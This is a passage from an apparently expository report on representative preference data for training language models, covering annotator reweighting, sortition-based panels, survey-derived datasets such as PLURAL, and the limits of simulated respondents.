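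The weights also depend on which population the developer chooses to match. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of AI users, explains that weighting its respondents to match all adults would have added bias, since AI users tend to be younger and better educated. If 65% of an assistant's users were graduates, the weights in the example would be 0.72 and 3.5, and the effective sample would rise to 590. But a company that weights its annotators to match its current users gives little say to people who avoid the product because it serves them badly, or who never use it but are affected by it.

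### Where the weight enters training

A reward model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts annotators' choices. When an annotator prefers A to B, the loss for that comparison is −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ). It is close to zero if the model confidently predicted A and large if it confidently predicted B. With weights, the loss for the whole pool becomes

L = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ

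where wᵢ is the weight of annotator i and Lᵢ is the average loss on that annotator's comparisons. In the example, a mistake about a non-graduate costs the model nine times as much as the same mistake about a graduate. DPO can use the same weights, because its loss has the same form.

Averaging each annotator's judgments before applying the weights stops prolific annotators from dominating. Suppose each graduate judged 100 pairs and each non-graduate judged 20. If the developer skipped the averaging and weighted each graduate comparison by 0.56 and each non-graduate comparison by 5, non-graduates would supply only a sixth of the total weight instead of half. Anthropic's early reliance on a few prolific workers shows that such imbalances are realistic.

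Weights can also lose their effect as training goes on. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced neural networks early in training but mattered less with each further pass through the data, as long as the network could classify all its training examples correctly. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, illustrate this with images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned both distinctions at a similar pace and had made balanced progress by step 70. In their simplified model of this effect, the weighted and unweighted networks eventually reach the same result.

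*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, 2021) traces the problem to the logistic loss, which reward models and DPO both use. Once a model predicts a choice correctly, its loss shrinks almost exponentially as the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens. Multiplying that loss by 5 has nearly the same effect as narrowing the gap by ln 5, or about 1.6 points. If the model keeps widening the gap, that difference soon becomes negligible.

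How much this matters for preference data depends on whether annotators judged the same pairs. If graduates and non-graduates judge the same pair and disagree, no reward can fit all their choices, so the weights still determine the compromise. If each pair has only one judge, a large model could memorise every choice, whatever the weights. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites research in which weights affected larger models less than smaller ones. Developers can preserve more of the effect by stopping training after one or two passes through the data. They can also penalise large parameters, though Byrd and Lipton point out that nobody has a principled way to choose a penalty that produces the intended weighting.

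Developers should also use survey weights when they test a model. In experiments with a method based on decision trees, *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) found that models trained with and without survey weights performed about the same in unweighted tests. The weighted model's advantage appeared only when the tests were weighted too. The paper advises teams that can weight only training or testing to weight testing.

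### What weights cannot correct

Reweighting works if the pool includes people from every group, if those people resemble the rest of their group, and if the strata capture whatever makes people disagree.

The first condition can fail gradually. If non-graduates are half the population but the pool of 1,000 contains fewer and fewer of them, the effective sample collapses:

| Non-graduates in the pool | Weight of each | Effective sample |
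|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 500 | 4 |
| 0 | undefined | none |

If the pool has only one non-graduate, that person's choices make up half the training signal, and if it has none, the formula divides by zero. A developer can cap very large weights, which leaves the group underrepresented, or merge an empty group with a similar one. Merging Catholics with Protestants, for instance, would give Christians the right total weight even if nobody in the pool had ever attended a funeral Mass.

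The second condition can fail in a pool that looks well balanced. Non-graduates who do paid tasks online may be younger and less religious than other non-graduates. Suppose 80% of all non-graduates prefer the reply with prayer, but only 60% of those in the pool do. Then 55% of the population prefers that reply, but the weighted pool still puts its support at 45%. Weighting has reduced the error, but the other reply still ranks first.

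Some of the best evidence on reweighting comes from polling. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) compared more than 30,000 interviews from three online panels that people had chosen to join with 24 benchmarks from high-quality US government surveys. Without weights, the estimates were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. The best of many weighting methods reduced this to about 6 points, removing only 30% of the bias. Raising the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people improved the best result by just 0.2 points. Annotators recruited online are also self-selected, so weighting probably leaves a good deal of bias in preference data too, although there is no government benchmark to measure it against.

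Careless or dishonest answers do more harm to reweighted results when they come disproportionately from small groups. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) discusses research that found such answers concentrated in particular subgroups of opt-in surveys, and warns that simply removing these respondents may increase the bias. If ten of the 100 non-graduates click at random, they make up 1% of the pool but 5% of the weighted total. A developer should check the work of highly weighted annotators with extra care, but should not judge it by how often they agree with the majority, since their disagreement may be the reason for weighting them.

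The third condition concerns the choice of strata. Suppose 80% of believers and 20% of non-believers prefer the reply with prayer, whatever their education. Half the population believes, but only 10% of the pool does, among graduates and non-graduates alike. Weighting by education leaves support for the reply with prayer at 26%, compared with 50% in the population. It also cuts the developer's effective sample from 1,000 to 360 without bringing the estimate any closer to the population figure.

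Pew Research Center found that the choice of variables mattered more than the choice of statistical method. On questions about political engagement, the unweighted estimates were off by 22.3 points. Weighting by basic demographics reduced this error by only 2.9 points. Adding political variables, including party affiliation, ideology and whether people identified as evangelical Christians, reduced it by a further 8.8. More elaborate methods never improved the average by more than 0.3 points over raking, a basic technique that adjusts the weights to match one trait at a time and repeats until all the traits fit. Two studies of opt-in surveys that Pew cites elsewhere found that demographic weighting often barely reduced bias and sometimes increased it.

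It is less clear which traits matter most for judging language models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) had people compare models and measured how far a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. A developer who wants to know which model the public prefers therefore has a reason to weight by age. These averages may be a poor guide to particular prompts, since older and younger people can differ over style while believers and atheists differ over how to console someone. Age is also one of the four traits that barely helped Orlikowski and colleagues predict how a new annotator would rate a text.

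Developers can weight only by traits they have recorded, which is one reason Xu and colleagues recommend collecting information about annotators from the start. If OpenAI and Anthropic never asked their early annotators about religion, for instance, they cannot weight by it now.

Each extra trait also divides the pool into smaller strata. Five religious groups, four age groups, two levels of education and two genders make 80 combinations. A pool of 1,000 would average 12.5 annotators per combination, and many combinations would be empty. Raking avoids this by matching each trait separately, but a raked pool can have the right share of Catholics and the right share of people over 60 without including any Catholics over 60.

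Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) handles small strata differently, by estimating each stratum's opinion partly from its own members and partly from similar strata. It then weights those estimates by population share. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) applies a related method to users' ratings of a language model's answers, grouped by topic. Standard MRP takes the sample as given, so the paper adds a model of which interactions lead users to leave feedback. This would help a company that relies on ratings from its own users, who may respond mainly when an answer is very good or very bad. With MRP, an empty stratum's views are still a guess based on similar strata. MRP also needs a separate model for each question, which makes it easier to use for measuring a group's overall satisfaction than for weighting thousands of different comparisons.

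### Copying annotations to match a population

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether post-stratification, when its conditions hold, improves a trained model. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, turns the weights into whole numbers and includes each annotation that many times in the training data. For the pool of graduates and non-graduates, it would multiply both weights by 1.8 to get 1 and 9, so each non-graduate's judgements would appear nine times. This works with any training software, but the copies add no new information.

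Eckman and colleagues started with 3,000 tweets and 12 people's judgements of whether each was offensive and whether it was hate speech. They then simulated a population made up equally of two types of people. Type A was less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B was more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. Take a tweet that half the original annotators found offensive. With a difference of 20 points, a type A person has a 30% chance of calling it offensive and a type B person has a 70% chance. The four training sets would then give these results on average:

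| Training set | Type A judgements | Type B judgements | Share calling the tweet offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 | 43% |
| Unbalanced, same size | 9 | 3 | 40% |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, plus a copy of each | 50% |

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each set to classify tweets as offensive or not. They measured calibration by comparing the model's probability that a tweet was offensive with the share of the original annotators who called it offensive. Models trained on the adjusted set were about as well calibrated as those trained on the representative set, however strong the simulated bias. Models trained on the unbalanced sets became less well calibrated as the bias grew. Accuracy at predicting the yes-or-no label hardly differed between the sets.

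The same could happen with a reward model. In the prayer example, the weighted and unweighted reward models both give the secular reply a higher reward, so they would get the same result on an accuracy test, which checks only which reply scores higher. But the gaps between the two replies' rewards are 0.20 and 0.71 respectively, and fine-tuning turns that difference into a large difference in behaviour. A developer that checks only accuracy could easily conclude that an unrepresentative pool had done no harm.

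The results for hate speech were less encouraging. PAIR did not improve calibration, and at moderate levels of bias even the representative set did worse than the others. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech, which made up about 17% of the judgements, and to the design of their simulation. The standard used to measure calibration probably also contributed. If none of the original annotators called a tweet hateful, the simulated rate for type A people stayed at zero, while type B people might call it hateful 20% of the time. The simulated population's average was then 10%, but the correct answer was still set at zero, so a model that matched the population scored worse. On tweets that divided the original annotators fairly evenly, where this problem does not arise, the representative and adjusted sets tended to give better calibration than the unbalanced ones for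 both tasks.

The simulation guaranteed two of the conditions most doubtful in practice. A person's type was the only source of systematic disagreement, and the type B annotators in the pool judged exactly as the missing ones would have. PAIR therefore shows that, under these conditions, the benefit of correct weights can carry over to a trained classifier. It doesn't show how often real annotators meet them, a question Eckman and colleagues also raise. They advise developers to identify the traits that affect both people's willingness to annotate and their judgements, and to weight by those traits.

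### Selecting annotators by lot

Instead of weighting everyone, a developer can select a smaller group that matches the population. Citizens' assemblies do this by sortition, or selection by lot. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite a large random sample, and those who volunteer form a pool. An algorithm then draws a panel at random from the pool, subject to quotas, such as exactly 50 women among 100 members. Some groups volunteer less often, so their volunteers must have a higher chance of selection for the panel to meet its quotas.

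*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a 2026 paper, applies this to preference data through a method called Democratic Preference Optimization. The method uses the LEXIMIN algorithm, which makes the smallest chance of selection as large as the quotas allow, then the next smallest, and so on. Its Hard Panel version trains only on the choices of one panel drawn by lot, while its Soft Panel version keeps every annotator and weights each by their chance of being on the panel.

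With a single trait, the Soft Panel is the same as post-stratification. To draw a balanced panel of 100 from the 900 graduates and 100 non-graduates, the lottery must give each graduate a 5.6% chance and each non-graduate a 50% chance. These chances have the same one-to-nine ratio as the weights of 0.56 and 5. With several traits, the lottery also produces weights for people with unusual combinations of traits. The researchers proved that the Soft Panel's loss equals the Hard Panel's loss averaged over every panel the lottery might draw.

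They tested both versions on PRISM, which records its participants' demographics. They set quotas on seven attributes to match the US population. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using DPO, and compared each with an untrained base model, a model trained on all of PRISM, and one trained on PRISM's own representative US sample. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles in Anthropic's public constitution, then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times. The table shows how many of the other four models each model outranked on average.

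| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Passes through the data | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

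Weighting helped only slightly. At the largest size, GPT-5.2 preferred the Soft Panel model's answer to the unweighted model's 52% of the time. The Soft Panel's lead grew from 0.04 to 0.08 as the models got larger, which seems to contradict the research on weights in larger networks. The findings are compatible if two passes were too few for the weights' effect to fade. The Hard Panel did much better, beating the unweighted model 62% of the time, although it discarded nine-tenths of the data.

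### Why the panel that discarded data came first

Representativeness alone does not easily explain this result, because the Soft Panel has the same demographic targets and wastes less data. In the pool of 900 graduates and 100 non-graduates, the largest balanced panel has 200 members, while weighting all 1,000 people gives an effective sample of 360. The researchers suggest that the Hard Panel beat PRISM's US sample because the lottery gives people with rare combinations of traits a reasonable chance of selection and treats demographically identical people equally. But the Soft Panel takes its weights from the same lottery, so these advantages cannot account for the gap between the two panels.

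Repetition may be part of the explanation. The researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, which meant about 20 passes through the data for the Hard Panel model and two for the Soft Panel model. In the table, scores rise with the number of passes at every size. The researchers partly addressed this by shortening the training of the two models with less data until their parameters had moved about as far from the base model as the others' had. The order stayed the same, but the Hard Panel model's training still included more than 12 passes.

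Luck could also have contributed, because the researchers drew only one panel of 145 people for the main comparison. Their confidence intervals reflect variation in GPT-5.2's rankings but not variation between possible panels. A panel might by chance contain unusually careful annotators, or people whose tastes resemble GPT-5.2's. None of the five models was trained on data from 145 people chosen at random without quotas. If several such random panels did as well as several quota panels with the same amount of training, demographic balance would not be the reason for the Hard Panel's success.

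The researchers also tested their method on a second preference dataset and concluded that its benefits depend on the data. The Soft Panel was more competitive when selecting a panel meant throwing away much of the better data. A developer with many interchangeable annotators might therefore lose little by selecting a panel, while one whose best annotators come from an overrepresented group would do better to keep them and reduce their weight.

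The test is weak evidence about people with minority views, since a model can follow principles that most contributors agreed on without serving those who disagreed. The test also used an AI judge to apply those principles, rather than the Americans who wrote them. Only 56 of the 145 panel members belonged to PRISM's US study, and most of the others came from Britain and elsewhere. Those others matched Americans in age, religion and other recorded attributes, but a British Catholic and an American one may expect different things from a reply to someone in mourning.

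The Hard Panel's success is at best indirect evidence for broader recruitment. The researchers chose the panel from people PRISM had already recruited, so their comparison could show at most that a developer should select more carefully from its existing pool. But that selection depended on the pool's breadth. Even with hundreds of Americans in PRISM, the researchers drew on participants from other countries to have enough candidates for quotas on seven attributes. They could not have drawn a similar panel from the 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT.

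A developer could test recruitment by choosing a group with few members in its annotator pool and training two models. It would train the first on the existing annotators, weighted to match the population. It would train the second after replacing some of the overrepresented annotators with new members of that group, keeping the number of comparisons and training steps the same. Members of the group who had annotated for neither model would then judge the replies. If they liked both models equally, weighting would have been enough for them.

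## Using surveys and simulated respondents in place of annotators

Weighting cannot help a group that has no members in the pool, and developers cannot always find members to recruit. Even PRISM has only nine participants from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe, according to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). Large social surveys do reach these countries. They interview nationally representative samples face to face in widely spoken local languages, so they include people who would never sign up for online tasks. Developers could use the survey answers to infer which replies such people would prefer. They could also use simulated respondents, language models asked to answer as a person with a given profile would. These models can label thousands of comparisons in minutes for the price of running them.

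Both methods rely on a model for some of the information. Survey respondents say what they value but don't compare two replies to a mourner, so a model has to infer which reply they would prefer. With simulated respondents, a model chooses between the replies without anyone asking the people it simulates.

### From a survey answer to a comparison

PLURAL is a preference dataset that Agarwal and colleagues derived from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about prescriptive beliefs, which are beliefs about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as the belief that children should be obedient. They dropped questions about perceptions of the world (such as whether elections are fair), belief in God, and personal practices such as attending religious services, because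 they reasoned that only prescriptive beliefs indicate what a model should recommend. That makes sense for many dilemmas, but whether people worship may predict their preferred reply to the grieving daughter better than any question the filter kept.

The researchers then drew 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching national figures for sex, age and education. For each person and each group of questions, a language model received the person's demographic profile, the questions and the person's answers. It wrote five "triplets", each containing a request for advice, a preferred reply that agreed with the person's answers, and a dispreferred reply that argued for something else. In a second stage, a model expanded both replies into the sort of answer an assistant gives. In one triplet, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred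 reply advises against it and suggests reporting the danger through official channels. Agarwal and colleagues report roughly 500,000 triplets in total, although five for each of 2,000 people and 41 question groups would be 410,000.

This procedure uses real people's answers to establish how important a value is, but relies on a language model for what the value means in practice. A respondent may have told an interviewer that family matters a great deal to her without saying whether that means moving in with her widowed mother or phoning her every evening, so that detail comes from the model that writes the triplet. The Turkish findings on equality suggest that this can go badly wrong.

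Agarwal and colleagues read 50 triplets and found that 49 were consistent with the survey answers they were based on. Some contained convincing local detail, such as Brazilian job-search sites, but one mentioned a cannabis shop in Japan, where marijuana is illegal. Reading the triplets can show whether a reply fits a survey answer, but not whether the respondent would have chosen that reply.

They also tested whether differences between people survived the conversion. A classifier correctly identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4% of the time using only the survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the triplets, compared with 20% by chance, so much of the difference between countries remained. Within countries, the pattern of distances between respondents changed by only about 5% of the average distance. However, the researchers first divided the distances in each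 dataset by that dataset's average, so this test would not have detected a conversion that made everybody more alike by the same factor.

### What models learned from the survey

To see whether a model could learn from PLURAL, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on one country's triplets at a time. They compared the resulting models with GLOBE, a separate study that surveyed more than 17,300 middle managers to score societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and future orientation. Each model answered 900 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. The error is the average distance between a model's scores and the country's GLOBE scores.

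Compared with the untuned model, training on PLURAL reduced the error in all five countries tested, by between 15.7% in Japan and 27.7% in India. Telling the untuned model which country the user came from reduced it by 1.4–6.3%, which could have been chance. For India, the researchers also ran the same two-stage process on short invented personas, without any survey answers:

| Training data for India | Average error | Reduction |
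|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | – |
| About 5,000 triplets from invented personas | 1.21 | 7.0% |
| About 5,000 PLURAL triplets | 1.07 | 18.1% |
| All 18,096 PLURAL training triplets | 0.94 | 27.7% |

Most of the benefit therefore depended on real people's answers, and a developer that invented respondents instead of surveying people would have lost it.

An error of 0.94 is still large. The five countries' real GLOBE profiles are only 0.49 points apart on average, so another country's profile would probably match India's better than the model trained on Indian answers does. The five trained models were only 0.09 points apart on average, 18% of the real variation between the countries. Training moved the Indian model by at least 0.36 points, so most of that movement was probably common to all five models, which may have learned mainly to answer less like the original Llama. Agarwal and colleagues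 attribute the lost variation partly to DPO, since ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies kept up to 30% of the variation. A developer can test for this problem by scoring each country's model against the other countries' profiles. If the model trained on Japanese answers matches India's profile almost as well as the Indian model does, the Japanese model has learned little that is specific to either country.

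### Judging what is typical

Agarwal and colleagues also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare replies from the PLURAL model and the untuned model without knowing which was which. Evaluators chose the PLURAL model's reply 66% of the time. The figure was 72% in India and 71% in Japan, but only 58% in Brazil, where the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' GLOBE scores differed most, so users would notice a difference less often in ordinary conversations.

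In a harder comparison, evaluators judged the PLURAL model against one trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by about 3,500 real annotators in five countries. After filtering, Community Alignment supplied 53,988 training rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, while PLURAL supplied about 18,000 for each. Evaluators still preferred the PLURAL model's replies 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil, though the combined figure of 57% was not statistically significant. Survey-based data thus did at least as well as a larger set of real choices at this task. But the task suited PLURAL, because its replies take sides in dilemmas much like those in the test, while the annotators had chosen among ordinary assistant answers.

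The researchers asked evaluators to choose the reply "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, because they thought a small sample could judge national tendencies better than it could represent them. The result therefore doesn't show which reply matched the evaluators' own values, and people can recognise a national norm but reject it. One Japanese evaluator wrote that society there emphasises harmony but that he or she personally cared more about individual expression. A model that scores well on typicality could serve such a person worse than the untuned model. The survey asked separately which reply matched the evaluator's own values, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report the answers.

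When recruiting evaluators, the researchers ran into the same problem PLURAL was meant to avoid. Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so nobody from either country judged the models trained for them. In India, 52 of the 68 evaluators were under 30 and 53 were men. The researchers used English for all the triplets to separate values from language, so the results do not show how a model would console someone in Hindi or Shona.

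PLURAL also reproduces whatever respondents said. If someone told the interviewer that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains replies arguing for that. Agarwal and colleagues leave others to decide how to handle such views. In Coyne's terms, the survey is evidence of what a community thinks, and a developer that trains on it without further review treats the survey as an authority. The trained models changed little on gender egalitarianism, possibly because earlier safety training limited the change.

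### Deciding whom to ask

Instead of replacing annotators entirely, a developer can let a model label most comparisons and spend its budget on asking people about the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way to choose those questions, called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition. They start by giving each person i a score U between 0 and 1 for how accurately the labels represent that person's choices. A question that the person has answered counts as fully accurate. For the others, the score falls with the squared difference between the model's predicted probability and the actual choice. The method then tries to maximise total welfare:

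J = Σ wᵢ · (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

In the formula, the weight wᵢ can be higher for members of a group the developer has designated, such as mourners for a bereavement service. The exponent ρ controls how much extra priority goes to people whom the labels currently represent badly. With ρ at 1, the method maximises the weighted average, and lower values give more priority to people with the lowest scores. The small constant ε, which Ding and colleagues set at 0.5, keeps the formula defined and slightly reduces that extra priority.

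At each step the method asks the question with the largest expected gain, which is approximately proportional to

sᵢⱼ · wᵢ · (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1)

where sᵢⱼ is the expected error in the model's guess about person i's answer to question j. Suppose the labels score 0.75 for a villager and 0.90 for a student, and the model's guess about each is equally doubtful. With ρ at −5, asking the villager is worth (1.40 / 1.25)⁶, or about twice as much as asking the student. If the student belongs to a designated group with double weight, the two come out almost level. After each choice, the method updates that person's estimated score, so the villager's priority declines as the questions about her accumulate. Ding and colleagues prove that this step-by-step rule finds the best set of questions for the estimated welfare, though not necessarily for the real one.

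Estimating s is difficult before anybody has answered. The researchers compare the small model that supplies the labels with the average of three larger ones. If the small model gives a 90% chance that the villager prefers the secular reply and the larger models average 30%, the expected error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If the larger models also average 90%, the expected error is 0.09, and the method will probably spend its budget elsewhere. The method therefore finds mistakes that the larger models do not make. If every model is wrong about villagers in the same way, the comparison does not reveal the error, so it gives no reason to ask a villager.

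In the training experiments, Ding and colleagues bought labels for 20% of the comparisons, simulated the rest, and trained a four-billion-parameter model on both. They tested how well it predicted choices on new comparisons, relative to a model trained entirely on simulated labels and one trained entirely on true labels. Their method closed 75–86% of the gap between those two models, while a rival method with the same budget closed 50–59%. The rival was 0.3 to 0.5 points behind on a 100-point scale, which suggests that the whole gap was about one or two points. Changing the welfare priorities made even less difference. In the two collections where the researchers tried four settings of these priorities, no measure for the people seen in training varied by more than 0.13 points.

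The "human" labels in these experiments came from a model, which labelled the preferences of synthetic personas. The 75–86% result therefore shows that one model's labels can efficiently correct another model's guesses about invented people. Real annotators would also get tired or change their minds. The experiment on African personas collected 9,424 labels for 77 of them, or about 122 each.

Ding and colleagues did use real answers in a separate test of how to choose which questions to buy, though they didn't train a model on them. The test covered 3,130 Americans who had each answered 30 opinion questions with three to five options. Before any answers were bought, the small model's guesses scored between 42 and 44 out of 100, worse than the 60 to 67 that equal probabilities for every option would have scored. On the synthetic personas, where each question had two options, the same model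 scored about 82, better than the 75 for equal probabilities. Larger models would surely do better on real people, but the contrast shows how much easier it is for a model to predict another model's idea of a person. With a fifth of the real answers, the new method beat random selection by three to five points. These results support choosing questions carefully, but they give little reason to trust the simulated labels that fill the rest of the dataset.

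### How many people a simulation is worth

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses the accuracy of simulations as a number of human respondents, which developers can compare directly with recruitment. A simulation is worth r respondents if its estimates of public opinion are as accurate, on average, as those from a random sample of r people. On 961 questions from older surveys, 16 language models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, the models were worth between 7 and 49.

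A random sample of 23 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so even the best simulation is a poor replacement for a quota of 100. Simulation is also weakest where the need is greatest. In survey programmes covering Africa, Latin America and a wide range of other countries, the best model was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 respondents. It was also much less accurate on some questions than its average suggests, with a tenth of the questions accounting for half of its squared error.

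Combining several models barely improves on using the best one. Bang and colleagues found that all 16 models together were as informative as 25 respondents, only two more than the best model alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. This is a problem for any method that looks for errors by comparing models, including Ding and colleagues' rule for choosing questions, since models may agree only because they learned from the same text.

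Simulations become much more useful when they start from real answers. For demographic and political subgroups in a weekly American poll, the best model alone was as accurate as a sample of 27 members of the subgroup. When the researchers gave it the poll's overall result for the same question, it was as accurate as a sample of 163. A developer can also combine a simulation with a real sample. Combining 50 randomly chosen annotators with a simulation as accurate as a sample of 23 gives an estimate as good as one from 73 annotators, which reduces the margin of error from about 14 points to 11. For this to work, the developer has to weight the simulation as 23 people rather than add 10,000 simulated votes that would swamp the real ones.

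### Simulated groups agree too much

Simulated respondents can give a fairly accurate estimate of average opinion even when they are unrealistic as individuals. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked four models to answer as particular people from an American survey and from a survey of values in 63 countries. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulations. The models exaggerated the influence of demographics for nearly every combination of question and group, and the more capable ones did so at least as much as the smallest. On the international questions, all four models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a table listing the most common answer among real people with the same demographics.

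Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, looked at the same problem within groups. They gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and checked whether each simulated person's answers were closer to the centre of their demographic group than the real person's were. A real person drawn at random from the same group would be closer about half the time. GPT-5.1's simulated people were closer 81% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's 83%. Yet profiles made the answers of five of the seven models more accurate on average. Both findings can hold because the best single guess about a stranger is usually close to the group's average. Such guesses are reasonable predictions, but a collection of them is not a sample of the group, since a hundred simulated Catholics may all give the typical Catholic's answers.

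More information about each person does not reliably solve this. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with simulated conversations about careers or investments, all seven models pulled people less strongly towards the group's centre. But in a preliminary test, adding facts about a person's values to the demographic profile raised GPT-5.1's stereotyping rate from 81% to 93%. *Necessary for What?* (2026) cites research in which simulations built from hundreds of a person's own answers behaved much like simulations given only that person's demographics. This is a concern for PLURAL, which gives its generating models both a person's answers and their demographics.

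Simulated respondents can get the direction of a difference between groups wrong. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that they ranked 22 questions by average answer quite well, with a correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking. But they predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than White respondents, when the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

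The evidence for simulated respondents is no better when they judge texts, a task closer to what annotators do. Occhipinti and colleagues compared language models' ratings with those of the groups named in their prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 points more offensive than the average annotator did. Telling a chat-tuned model to judge as a Black annotator raised its ratings by 0.080, which left them further from Black annotators' actual ratings than when the prompt mentioned no group. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, but telling the models to judge as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The same prompts helped models without chat training, so the stereotyping may come partly from that training. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that such prompts should not replace recruiting people from the group.

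Simulations can be more accurate when a model writes several different perspectives for each demographic group instead of one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demographic Pluralism*. Across four language models, it reduced the error in estimates of national opinion by 8–26% compared with an earlier method that represented each broad community with a single model. The method uses no survey answers, so it could be applied to questions that no pollster has asked. It worked slightly better when every group counted equally than when groups counted in proportion to their population. With an accurate sample of each group, the correct proportions should help, so this is another sign that simulated groups do not behave like real ones.

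### When a substitute is good enough

A survey can replace recruited annotators when the developer wants to know how many people hold a view or how important a value is to them. For example, it can show that a sizeable minority would want religious comfort when grieving, and provide data for simulating that minority's opinions. This may be nearly enough to establish the range of reasonable answers, provided that someone who knows the tradition checks the reply written for that minority. But a survey cannot show which of two prayers a mourner would find consoling unless it asked about something very similar.

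Simulated respondents are most useful alongside real ones, either to supplement a small sample or to find prompts that might divide people before the developer pays annotators to judge those prompts. They are least reliable for groups that have written little online. They also cannot replace people on a panel that is supposed to hold authority, because the people they represent have not taken part in the decision.

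A simulation can fail by making members of a group agree with one another, and differ from other groups, more than real people do. A check of the overall average can easily miss this. In the earlier example of two equally large groups, 43% of one and 57% of the other preferred the reply that mentions prayer. If a simulation gave 10% and 90% instead, the average would still be 50%, but group membership would explain 64% of the variation in choices instead of 2%. A developer can detect this problem by adding simulated members of each group to the kind of pilot it would run before recruiting.

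The harm from the error depends on the aim. A reward model trained on both groups together would score the two replies equally with or without the error. A steerable model trained on each group separately would learn a reward gap of about 2.2 points instead of 0.3, and fine-tuning would widen the difference further. It would then mention prayer to nearly everyone in one group and hardly anyone in the other, although more than four in ten people in each group would have preferred the opposite.

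## Writing candidate responses that let disagreement show

Whether a developer recruits, reweights or simulates annotators, they can choose only among the replies they are shown. Suppose 100 Catholics and 100 atheists compare two replies to the grieving daughter, one suggesting friends and the other a bereavement counsellor. The pool is balanced, and the two groups may disagree sharply about prayer, but their choices show only which of these two suggestions they prefer. If the reward model later has to score a reply that mentions prayer, it must extrapolate from unrelated comparisons.

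A language model usually writes the candidate responses, so the data can only record preferences among the kinds of reply that the model tends to write. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when she wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. They tested how often the response people want is missing and how its absence affects training.

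### Two dimensions of values

They needed values on which people are known to differ, and took them from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Inglehart and Welzel looked for answers to the World Values Survey that tend to vary together, and found two main dimensions:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational.** Traditional values stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values stress reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change.
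- **Survival versus self-expression.** Survival values stress economic and physical security, and go with low trust and wariness of outsiders. Self-expression values stress tolerance, gender equality, the environment and a say in decisions.

Prayer and mourning rites lean traditional, while seeing the counsellor leans secular-rational. Zhang and colleagues chose two broad dimensions to make a negative result more informative, because a dataset that cannot reveal differences this large is unlikely to reveal subtler ones. They don't suggest that these dimensions cover everything people disagree about.

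### What 15,000 people chose

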